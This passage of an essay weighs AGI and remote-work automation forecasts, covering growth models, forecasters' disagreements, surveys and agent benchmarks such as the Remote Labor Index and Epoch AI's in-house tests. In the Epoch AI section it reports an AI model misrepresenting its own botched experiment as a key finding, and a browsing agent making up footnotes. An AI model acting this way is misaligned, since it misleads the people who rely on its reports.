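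On the first point, they think accelerating progress from software alone would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But research also needs experiments, which require chips. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. If researchers and computing power were equally important and had the same elasticity, even infinitely many researchers would speed up research only fivefold without more chips.

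Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Erdil later called his arguments on the subject "not very strong". He gave a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in the stock of chips.

For the second claim, Erdil and Barnett examined the 14 tasks in the official description of a medical scientist's job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The example is a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve this kind of lab work. But an automated AI researcher would still have to coordinate with a team and see a long project through, and Erdil and Barnett expect AI to master many jobs that are more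 routine before it can do that.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers several reasons why AI research might come first among remote jobs:

- AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would pay even if the first automated workers were scarce and expensive.
- AI companies understand the work, own records of it, and face few rules about who may do it.
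- Research rewards the best idea and forgives the bad ones. A company can use an AI researcher that has a brilliant idea one time in ten, but it can't use an accountant who closes the books correctly one month in ten.

The reply also argues that competing governments will care more about AI, chips and weapons research than about consumer welfare. It points to a feedback loop the essay doesn't discuss, in which AI improves chip technology as well as software.

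Events since then support the reply's claim about the order of automation, but not yet its claim about the size of the effect. Erdil and Barnett had pointed out that coding tools and better laboratory equipment hadn't led to an explosion in scientific progress. METR's estimate implies that AI alone sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Most accountants, meanwhile, still have their jobs. If the estimate is right, AI research is benefiting early. But that speedup is far below the tenfold acceleration that Erdil doubts, and AI still doesn't do the whole of a researcher's job.

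### What automating remote work would do to output

In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett estimated that automating remote work would at least double US output. He put remote and on-site work into a constant-elasticity production function and used his figure of 34 percent of tasks as the share of remote work. He then multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, an increase he thought tens of billions of digital workers could supply.

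His pessimistic case has an elasticity of 0.5. The function then becomes

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*),

where *R* is remote work and *N* is on-site work, both as multiples of today's level. If remote work grows a thousandfold and on-site work doesn't grow at all, output is 1 ÷ (0.00034 + 0.66), or about 1.5 times its old level. Barnett gets close to a doubling by assuming that half of the displaced remote workers move to on-site work. That raises *N* to 1.26 and output to 1.9.

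| Elasticity | Displaced workers who move to on-site work | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times the remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Half | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | All | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | Half | 5.6 | 12 |
| 10 | Half | 31 | 303 |

Barnett thought the optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10, was more likely and a tenfold expansion probable, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, and GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He thought it would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for on-site work, especially since millions of people had stopped working. Fitting the function to the data gave an elasticity of 12.9, which he advised readers to take with "a huge grain of salt". As a check, he looked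 at how easily skilled labor replaces unskilled labor, where a review of 682 estimates suggested an elasticity of about 4. He took his lower bound of 0.5 from studies of food, which people can't easily replace with other goods.

One objection, made in a published reply to Barnett, is that the jobs that moved online in 2020 were the ones that could move most easily. The fact that accountants could work from home doesn't show whether more accounting could make up for less bricklaying. Barnett's calculation also didn't account for government stimulus, which supported output during the pandemic.

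The reply's other main objection is that the elasticity needn't stay constant when remote work grows a thousandfold. In its example, consumers buy from an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, which both need some remote and some on-site work. At first, consumers can buy more accounting as it gets cheaper. Eventually both firms run short of on-site workers, and more remote work adds little. In one version of this model, the elasticity starts at about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case, yet output levels off at 2.3 times its original level. In another version, output still rises fiftyfold.

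According to the reply, 0.5 is also not a safe lower bound for the elasticity, because studies of how industries substitute one input for another have found values close to zero. At an elasticity of zero, output would rise only to the extent that displaced workers added to on-site work. If half of them moved, it would rise by 26 percent. These objections weaken the larger estimates most. The data from 2020 cannot show what would happen after a thousandfold increase, but output could double even with fairly strict bottlenecks.

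Barnett's calculation also depends on AI doing whole remote jobs. If AI did 90 percent of remote tasks instantly, people had to do the rest, and no task could substitute for another, remote work would increase only tenfold. Even at an elasticity of 10, output would then rise about 3.8 times instead of 303 times.

Forecasters with short timelines can accept Barnett's argument, because they expect the effects on the wider economy to add to those of faster AI research. Lifland and colleagues explain that he forecasts a faster takeoff than his model produces, to account for the automation of chip research, chip production and the general economy. If automated researchers also produced capable robots, on-site labor would become plentiful too, ending the shortage behind Barnett's pessimistic case.

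## Why forecast dates for automating remote work differ by decades

In a November 2023 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject, forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2023. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. All three were answering the same question, so a difference in wording can't explain the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo's median and Erdil's.

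Most published forecasts are hard to compare. One person gives a date for automating AI research, another for AI that beats professionals in every office job, and readers take both as predictions of AGI. Such dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

### What divided the three forecasters

Kokotajlo and Cotra had the most in common. Like Davidson, they estimated how much training compute a capable enough AI would need, and then when a company could afford it. Kokotajlo's compute estimate was a few orders of magnitude (OOMs) lower than Cotra's, partly because he worried less about tasks with slow feedback, such as running a company, where it may take months to find out whether you are doing it right. If an AI needed vast numbers of months-long examples to learn such a task, training would be enormously expensive. Kokotajlo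 thought it could learn mostly from short examples, perhaps 100 trillion of them, and then practise on at most 100 million tasks lasting about twelve days each.

By the time of the debate, Cotra had accepted much of this, but she still thought automating remote work would take bigger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did. She gave about a 25 percent chance of AI that could do the remote jobs within three or four years, and he gave about 50. This difference led to medians nine years apart because both expected progress to slow down later. In 2023, AI companies could still increase training compute quickly by spending more, up to tens of billions of dollars a run. After that, they would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to do the jobs before this slowdown, so his median fell within the fast period. Cotra thought it probably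 wouldn't, so she spread most of her probability over the slower years that followed.

Erdil's 40-year forecast reflected a split between scaling working fairly soon and scaling not working at all, more than an expectation of 40 years of steady work. In *AI Timelines* he gave a 50 percent chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If the model was missing something important, he saw no other clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. Cotra put half of her probability within 13 years, so giving her view half the weight yields only about 25 percent by 2036. Erdil also put a third of his probability beyond 75 years and a fifth beyond 175.

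The three also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil usually multiplied a forecast to account for it, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that the law applies to plans and not to trends, since people don't halve the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He could easily picture AGI arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. His distinction is a good one, but it doesn't exempt his forecast from the law as fully as he thought, because judging how far a trend has to go before an AI can hold a job is a lot like making a plan.

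### Transfer to unfamiliar work

The most important disagreement about AI itself was over transfer, the ability to use what was learned in one kind of work to learn another. People evolved to hunt antelope, and the same brains can run companies. Cotra thought language models had nothing like this ability. When GPT-3 seemed to learn translation from a couple of examples, it had already learned both languages, and the examples only indicated that the user wanted a translation.

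Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected transfer to improve much within a few years. Cotra thought AI research could speed up anyway. She compared the first AI engineers to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon but would be hopeless at most other jobs. The AI would get its instinct for code from training. Erdil expected such an AI to have strange gaps that would keep it from doing all of even an engineer's job. It might lose the thread of a long argument, fail to work out why a complicated program was slow, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. He was struck by reports that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly, although a full solution to the game could well have been in its training data.

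If AI skills don't transfer well between kinds of work, that matters more for automating remote work in general than for automating AI research. Developers could train a system specialized for AI research, but to replace 99 percent of remote workers they would need another for accounting, another for insurance claims, and others for many more jobs. Cotra thought this would take only a few more years, because AI would be speeding up the research by then. Erdil didn't expect AI to do enough of the research to make it that fast.

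Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also interpreted benchmark results differently. Kokotajlo doubted that GPT-4 could be ten years and four orders of magnitude of training compute short of a remote engineer who thinks ten times as fast as a person. Cotra thought that gap sounded about right. Since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how much economic value would come from abilities that looked impressive in the lab. Kokotajlo accepted that this had happened but attributed it to the time companies need to turn a model into a product. In Erdil's median scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years and still be unable to do an ordinary job.

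### What would have changed their minds

Cotra's side of the transfer dispute suggested a test in which developers train an AI on platform games, puzzle adventures and visual novels, then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen. Erdil said he would shorten his timelines substantially if the AI played decently after an hour. Cotra would have moved close to Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't think his forecast depended on the result.

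He proposed a different test, a scenario in six stages that ends in superintelligence in late 2026. Each of them said how likely AGI by 2027 would be if events reached each stage:

| Events so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the scenario yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: its developer trains it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
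| Early 2025: a better model plays some new games decently at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30 to 95 percent surprised the others because they had interpreted the question differently. He had taken the last stage to mean that AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company. If AI could do only the research, with people handling everything else, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all.

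Kokotajlo has since commented that events reached roughly the late-2025 stage a few months behind schedule. If so, Cotra's estimate should have been about 75 percent. But in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, she gave a 5 percent chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board by the end of the year, and a 10 percent chance of near-full automation of AI research. The delay explains some of the difference, as does the scenario's definition of "AGI", which was less strict than her later milestones. The stages were also vague, and one participant warned at the time that it would be hard to decide whether they had happened. The table is therefore more useful as a record of what each person found surprising than as a set of promises.

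Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a more specific disagreement. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. By his account, he thought that within 4 years AI assistants could probably replace the engineers he would need, while Erdil thought they probably couldn't within 15. Whoever turned out to be wrong after 4 years would move towards the other's view. Given today's coding agents, Kokotajlo looks likely to be right. However, he would still design the experiments and interpret the results himself, so the outcome would be little evidence about whether AI could do the accountant's job.

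### How the dates have moved

Erdil's near-term predictions were too cautious. In 2023 he allowed five years for AI to reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported one less than two years later, in July 2025. He thought individual AI companies might be earning $30 billion a year in ten years, and after three Anthropic was earning at well over twice that rate. His median for automating remote work fell from 40 years (2063) to 30 (2055) by early 2025, and to about 20 (2045) that April. The last two estimates are for full automation rather than 99 percent of jobs, so if anything his view changed more than the dates suggest.

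Cotra shortened her timelines for a different reason, which was that AI agents improved faster than she expected. In late 2023 and early 2024 she funded tests of agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she expected agents to master them in two to three years. By early 2025 they seemed on course to do so in one to one and a half years. She said her timelines had become similar to those of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who placed himself at the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. The geometric mean of those forecasts, 4 and 13 years, is about 7 years, or 2032 when counted from early 2025.

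She said her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if the fast benchmark progress had come with good personal assistants. She had expected an agent that could reliably book flights and restaurants before any agent could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. The lack of good assistants had little effect on Kokotajlo's forecast, because he had never expected useful ones until a year or two before superintelligence.

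By March 2026 Cotra, now at METR, was revising her forecasts again. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The same year, Redwood Research reported that Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

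Kokotajlo's median has changed least. It was still 2027 in early 2025, then moved to a later date during 2025 and to an earlier one in 2026. When Eli Lifland and colleagues published their August update, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive work was less than two and a half years away, or by early 2029, and that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging as the date approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

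Many other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasters who have published several dated predictions. Most shortened their timelines between 2023 and early 2025. Several lengthened them during 2025, and everyone who published a revision between January and April 2026 shortened them again. They seem to be responding to the same news, but they started from very different forecasts. To put them all on one chart, FutureSearch treated their definitions of AGI as roughly the same, which it concedes is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

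### What happens when the question changes

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker milestone, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Since both forecasts come from the same website and crowds of similar size, most of the four-year difference is probably due to the definitions.

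Both definitions are sets of tests, and neither requires an AI to hold a job. A weakly general system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and learn an old Atari game. The general system has to pass as human during two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it, pass harder tests of knowledge and programming, and have the robotic skill to build a model car from instructions. The robotics requirement could delay the general system's date well past the automation of remote work, while AI might meet the other requirements years before it. An AI could pass the weaker set of tests in 2028 and still be unreliable at remote work, for example by guessing at the accountant's eleven unmatched payments.

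In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much harder milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

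Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Halving that figure gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the median would be later without the assumption. The institute also asked about the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

The 2032 and 2050 forecasts came from different people and used different definitions, so the 18-year gap can't be attributed to the stricter definition alone. Experts and superforecasters gave answers only three years apart when asked the same question, which suggests that the definition matters a good deal. But the institute has found that its median expert seems to underestimate AI progress substantially, so some of the gap probably reflects scepticism about AI. Separating the two effects would require asking one group both questions.

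### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish AI research, did something close to this. It asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and separately when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined answers were:

| Survey and probability | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, 50% | 2060 | 2164 |
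| 2023, 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 2023, 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 median date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the median for machines outperforming people at every task. A machine that outperformed people at every task could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Both questions were about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers and opposition from regulators can't explain the difference.

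AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the respondents came from the same population, and a change of wording that shouldn't have mattered moved the median forecast by almost twice the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts that same autumn. The most likely explanation is that the two phrases bring different things to mind. Someone thinking about an accountant's tasks might picture matching payments and drafting reports, while someone thinking about the occupation pictures a person who also knows when to call the sales manager. The phrase "every occupation" may also make people look for the hardest job to automate, such as priest or judge.

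When AI Impacts's researchers published the results in a journal, they reported the same two medians, 2047 and 2116. The answers date from 2023, before models that reason at length, so they are not a reliable guide to what AI researchers expect now. The gap between the two medians is more useful than either date, because it gives a reason to distrust any survey median on this subject unless the respondents also answered a differently worded version of the question.

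### One milestone and two finishing lines

Even people who agree on a definition can apply it differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland both forecast when the automated coder will arrive, which the AI Futures Project describes as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To get a date from METR's trend, each had to estimate the time horizon this would require at 80 percent reliability. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years of human work to one, while Lifland's was 125 years.

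Lifland thinks the difference is partly that Kokotajlo would accept a less reliable AI. The two also count time differently when many people work in parallel. The definition leaves unclear whether a project that takes a hundred engineers a year is a one-year task or a hundred-year task. One reader complained that no company will ever face the choice the definition describes, and that it could mean anything from surviving without human engineers to having already fired them as a waste of money. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better idea.

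Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier when he lowered the required time horizon from three years to one, but he also changed other settings. The lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at his doubling time of four months. It may save less, because doublings get faster in the model as AI begins to speed up research. Starting from Kokotajlo's settings, Lifland lengthened the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months, which moved the forecast for the automated coder from June to October 2028. He then raised the required horizon from 1 year to 125, which moved it to December 2029. That adds seven doublings in 14 months, or two months each, and at that rate Kokotajlo's lower requirement saved only about three months. Most of his revision therefore came from the faster trend.

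The general rule, when progress doubles at a steady rate, is

delay = doubling time × log₂(*k*),

where *k* is how many times higher the new requirement is. The table applies the rule to a fast trend and a much slower one.

| How much higher the requirement is | Delay if progress doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 3 years |
| 10 times | 13 months | 7 years |
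| 125 times | 2.3 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 20 years |

How a milestone is defined matters much less to people who expect fast progress than to people who don't. This could be why the AI Impacts dates for tasks and occupations are 10 years apart at 10 percent probability but 69 years apart at 50 percent. The 10 percent dates correspond to futures in which AI advances quickly, so a stricter milestone follows soon after a looser one.

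In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can fill nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outdoes the greatest geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will be less than one year, 50 percent that it will be less than four, and 75 percent that it will be less than ten. Someone who reported his date for the genius-level AI as his date for automating remote work would typically be about four years too late.

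### How much of the gap is about AI

When forecasters have thought carefully about the same question, dates that are decades apart need another explanation. With a four-month doubling time, the required horizon would have to rise by 60 doublings, or about a billion billion times, to delay the automated coder by 20 years, and nobody defines a coder that strictly. Anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's trend and believes it measures the right abilities will get a date close to his, even if they disagree about almost everything else in the definition.

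Erdil doesn't accept that the trend measures the right abilities. Greenblatt's forecasts partly support this doubt, although his timelines are much shorter than Erdil's. Redwood Research reports that he expected AI to reach a time horizon of years or decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. He still thought AI probably wouldn't fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If a horizon of decades on one set of tasks isn't enough to replace a researcher, the horizon is only a limited guide to work that is hard to check, including most of the accountant's week.

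People who agree on a concrete milestone can also disagree about its date. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. According to the magazine's introduction, Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They disagree about robots and about how much of factory workers' knowledge has never been written down.

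Kokotajlo's latest date for automating remote work is early 2029, and Erdil's is 2045, about 16 years later. The forecasts are no longer quite comparable. Kokotajlo's covers only 95 percent of remote jobs and assumes no government slowdown. Erdil's is for full automation, and he published it in April 2025, before much of the progress that has shortened other people's timelines. By Kokotajlo's estimate, requiring full automation would add a few years at most. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about whether agents that are good at programming will soon be good at work that can't be checked automatically.

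## How close current agents are to doing a remote worker's job

Since late 2025, researchers have tested agents on work that people had already done for pay, with human judges deciding whether the results are good enough. In the best-known of these tests, the share of projects that agents completed rose from one in 40 to about one in six within nine months. In another, which used an employer's own office tasks, every model tested in November 2026 fell short of what the employer expects of its staff.

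### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the briefs, the clients' files and their own finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications.

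An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project that is nearly right receives no partial credit. The evaluators agree 94.4 percent of the time.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or 6 of the 240. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. With so few projects, sampling error alone means Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 percent, but chance can't explain the whole increase.

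Some of the improvement came from a better setup rather than better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Employers could use the same setup, so the improvement still brings agents closer to doing a remote worker's job, but nobody has published how much of it is due to better models.

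Most of the work is still poor. In the original analysis, 46 percent of the failures involved amateurish quality and 36 percent involved incomplete work, such as a truncated video. Some agents drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Fable 5's failures are subtler. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier agents' attempts, but an evaluator who examined it found that the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 was asked to model a bathroom in 3D and render it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

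A client would have to open the model to discover this. If every attempt used Fable 5's full $150 limit, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in attempts, more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was lower because most attempts finished below the limit, but the $950 excludes the cost of the client's time spent finding the one good project in six.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes anything that requires talking to the client, so the 15.8 percent is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do. The index would leave out the accountant's call to the sales manager and her meeting with the auditor, and it includes a lot of 3D design and animation, which few remote workers do. An agent could therefore be better or worse at the accountant's job than its score suggests.

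### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried in February 2026 to hand three of his work tasks to AI. For one, he asked Claude Code to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model. It produced a working site, but the projections differed wildly from the real model's. For another, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

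The last task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Ho considers this grunt work, and it takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT's browsing agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt and chose tasks he expected to be hard. He gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of completing each one by the end of 2026. He gave it a 50 percent chance of completing the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028, and the article task by late 2028 or early 2029.

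Epoch AI turned this exercise into a regular test. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand, using a list for each task of what they would look for in a colleague's work. Only a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

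Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. On more open-ended tasks, Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but then put far too much into its own. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

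An accountant's employer would worry most about mistakes in work that looks finished. If an agent misreads the ledger and wrongly reports a fall in the margin, someone has to redo part of the work to find the error.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) came out on 17 November, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It reports results for Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although Astra and Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

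A string of failures like this can hide progress, for two reasons. One is that Epoch AI removes tasks that have become too easy. It dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. The other is that all-or-nothing grading responds late to improvement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently:

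| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An agent could improve steadily from meeting 65 percent of requirements to meeting 90 percent with little gain in usefulness, then become useful over the next few percentage points. Real requirements aren't independent, though, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models are meeting the easy ones first. If so, the remaining 35 percent will take longer than the first 65 percent did.

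### What METR's hours measure

Agents look much more capable when measured by METR's time horizons. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that it could complete about half of software tasks of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures and finding the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point reliably, and one or two different results could change the estimate substantially. The February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is safer to use.

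Few employers would hire someone who completed half of what they were given. In March 2025 the best public model's horizon at 80 percent success was only about a quarter of its horizon at 50 percent. With a fourfold gap like this, METR's type of curve simplifies to

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, this gives 80 percent success on three-hour tasks, 95 percent on 38-minute tasks and 99 percent on 7-minute tasks. On a task as long as the accountant's 40-hour week, it gives 23 percent. The size of the gap varies between models and the extremes are extrapolations, so these are illustrations of how much reliability costs, not measurements.

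These time horizons also apply only to software. Ho cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce 12 hours to between 7 and 18 minutes. Horizons for this kind of work have been doubling about twice a year, a rate that would make up the difference in about three years. Progress may have been faster since then. OpenAI says that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent and needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

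Time horizons don't predict which freelance projects agents can complete. The Center for AI Safety compared agents' performance with the time human professionals took on the projects, and found that agents did no worse on longer projects and, if anything, slightly better. Agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. These results give no reason to think time horizons could predict when remote jobs in general will be automated, even if they help predict when the automated coder will arrive.

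### Why the results disagree

In early 2026, GPT-5.2's benchmark results supported opposite conclusions about whether AI was ready to do office work. It matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, but completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Ho says benchmark designers favour clean tasks with definite endings because benchmarks need quick, regular scoring. An employee, by contrast, has to find out what the task is. When Claude wrote Ho's article, much of what it lacked was context, such as how he likes to write and what his colleagues believe. Missing context can explain why a model does well on GDPval and badly at Epoch AI, but it can't explain the freelance results, because those projects come with a full brief and all the files. Agents seem to struggle with the freelance work itself, much of which requires them to operate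 graphical software and judge how something looks.

Graders matter about as much as tasks. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. It was calibrated to agree with people about older models, but on newer ones it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
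|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it would be good enough for choosing between two of them but bad for deciding whether either could replace an employee. It has the same weakness as the agents, since checking a 3D model requires skill with the software that made it.

Companies' own results often use more lenient scoring. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work that gives partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Another of the launch results is more useful to an employer because it measures consistency, which work that recurs every month needs. On a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all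 five attempts and got the other 37.5 percent wrong at least once.

Enthusiastic users can be especially lenient judges of agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model is "almost" AGI. He told it to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to parks and water utilities, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This work is remarkable, and far more open-ended than anything in METR's tests. But it doesn't show that the business would earn $20,000, because no customer had to decide whether to pay for the newsletter. Mollick's definition of AGI also excludes most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

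### Arguing from the slope and from the level

People with short timelines look at how fast the scores are rising. The Center for AI Safety says the trend in its index directly measures how quickly remote work is being automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats the same rise as a reason to ask what will happen to the economy. His newsletter gives the July score as 16.1 percent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*).

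The table projects from only two scores, 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 15.8 percent in July 2026. They are weak evidence of a trend, and the projection depends on how you extend them. One column adds the same number of percentage points each month. The other assumes that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) keep doubling about every three months, as they did between those dates.

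| Share of projects completed acceptably | Same gain in points each month | Odds keep doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2028 | Early 2027 |
| 90% | Late 2030 | Around the end of 2027 |
| 99% | Early 2031 | Late 2028 |

Either column would be some evidence against Erdil's median forecast of 2045 for automating remote work. He could fairly answer that the index leaves out the long, collaborative, poorly specified work he expects to take longest to automate, and that some of the rise came from bigger budgets and better tools.

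Sceptics mostly point to how little agents can do now. If the best agents fail five freelance projects in six and every task Epoch AI gives them, it makes sense that businesses buy so much AI and still employ accountants. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also disputes how fast agents are improving. He argues that OpenAI's data on its own use of AI shows much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. He says that, at 80 percent success, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either an extension of METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Data from real work deserves a lot of weight, but it can understate what a model can do, because staff who don't trust an agent with a long project will give it several short ones.

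I think agents' current performance shows conclusively that no drop-in remote worker exists in December 2026, but it is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2029. Their rate of improvement is good evidence that they will soon complete many more projects that come with a clear brief, but much weaker evidence about jobs where much of the work is writing the brief.

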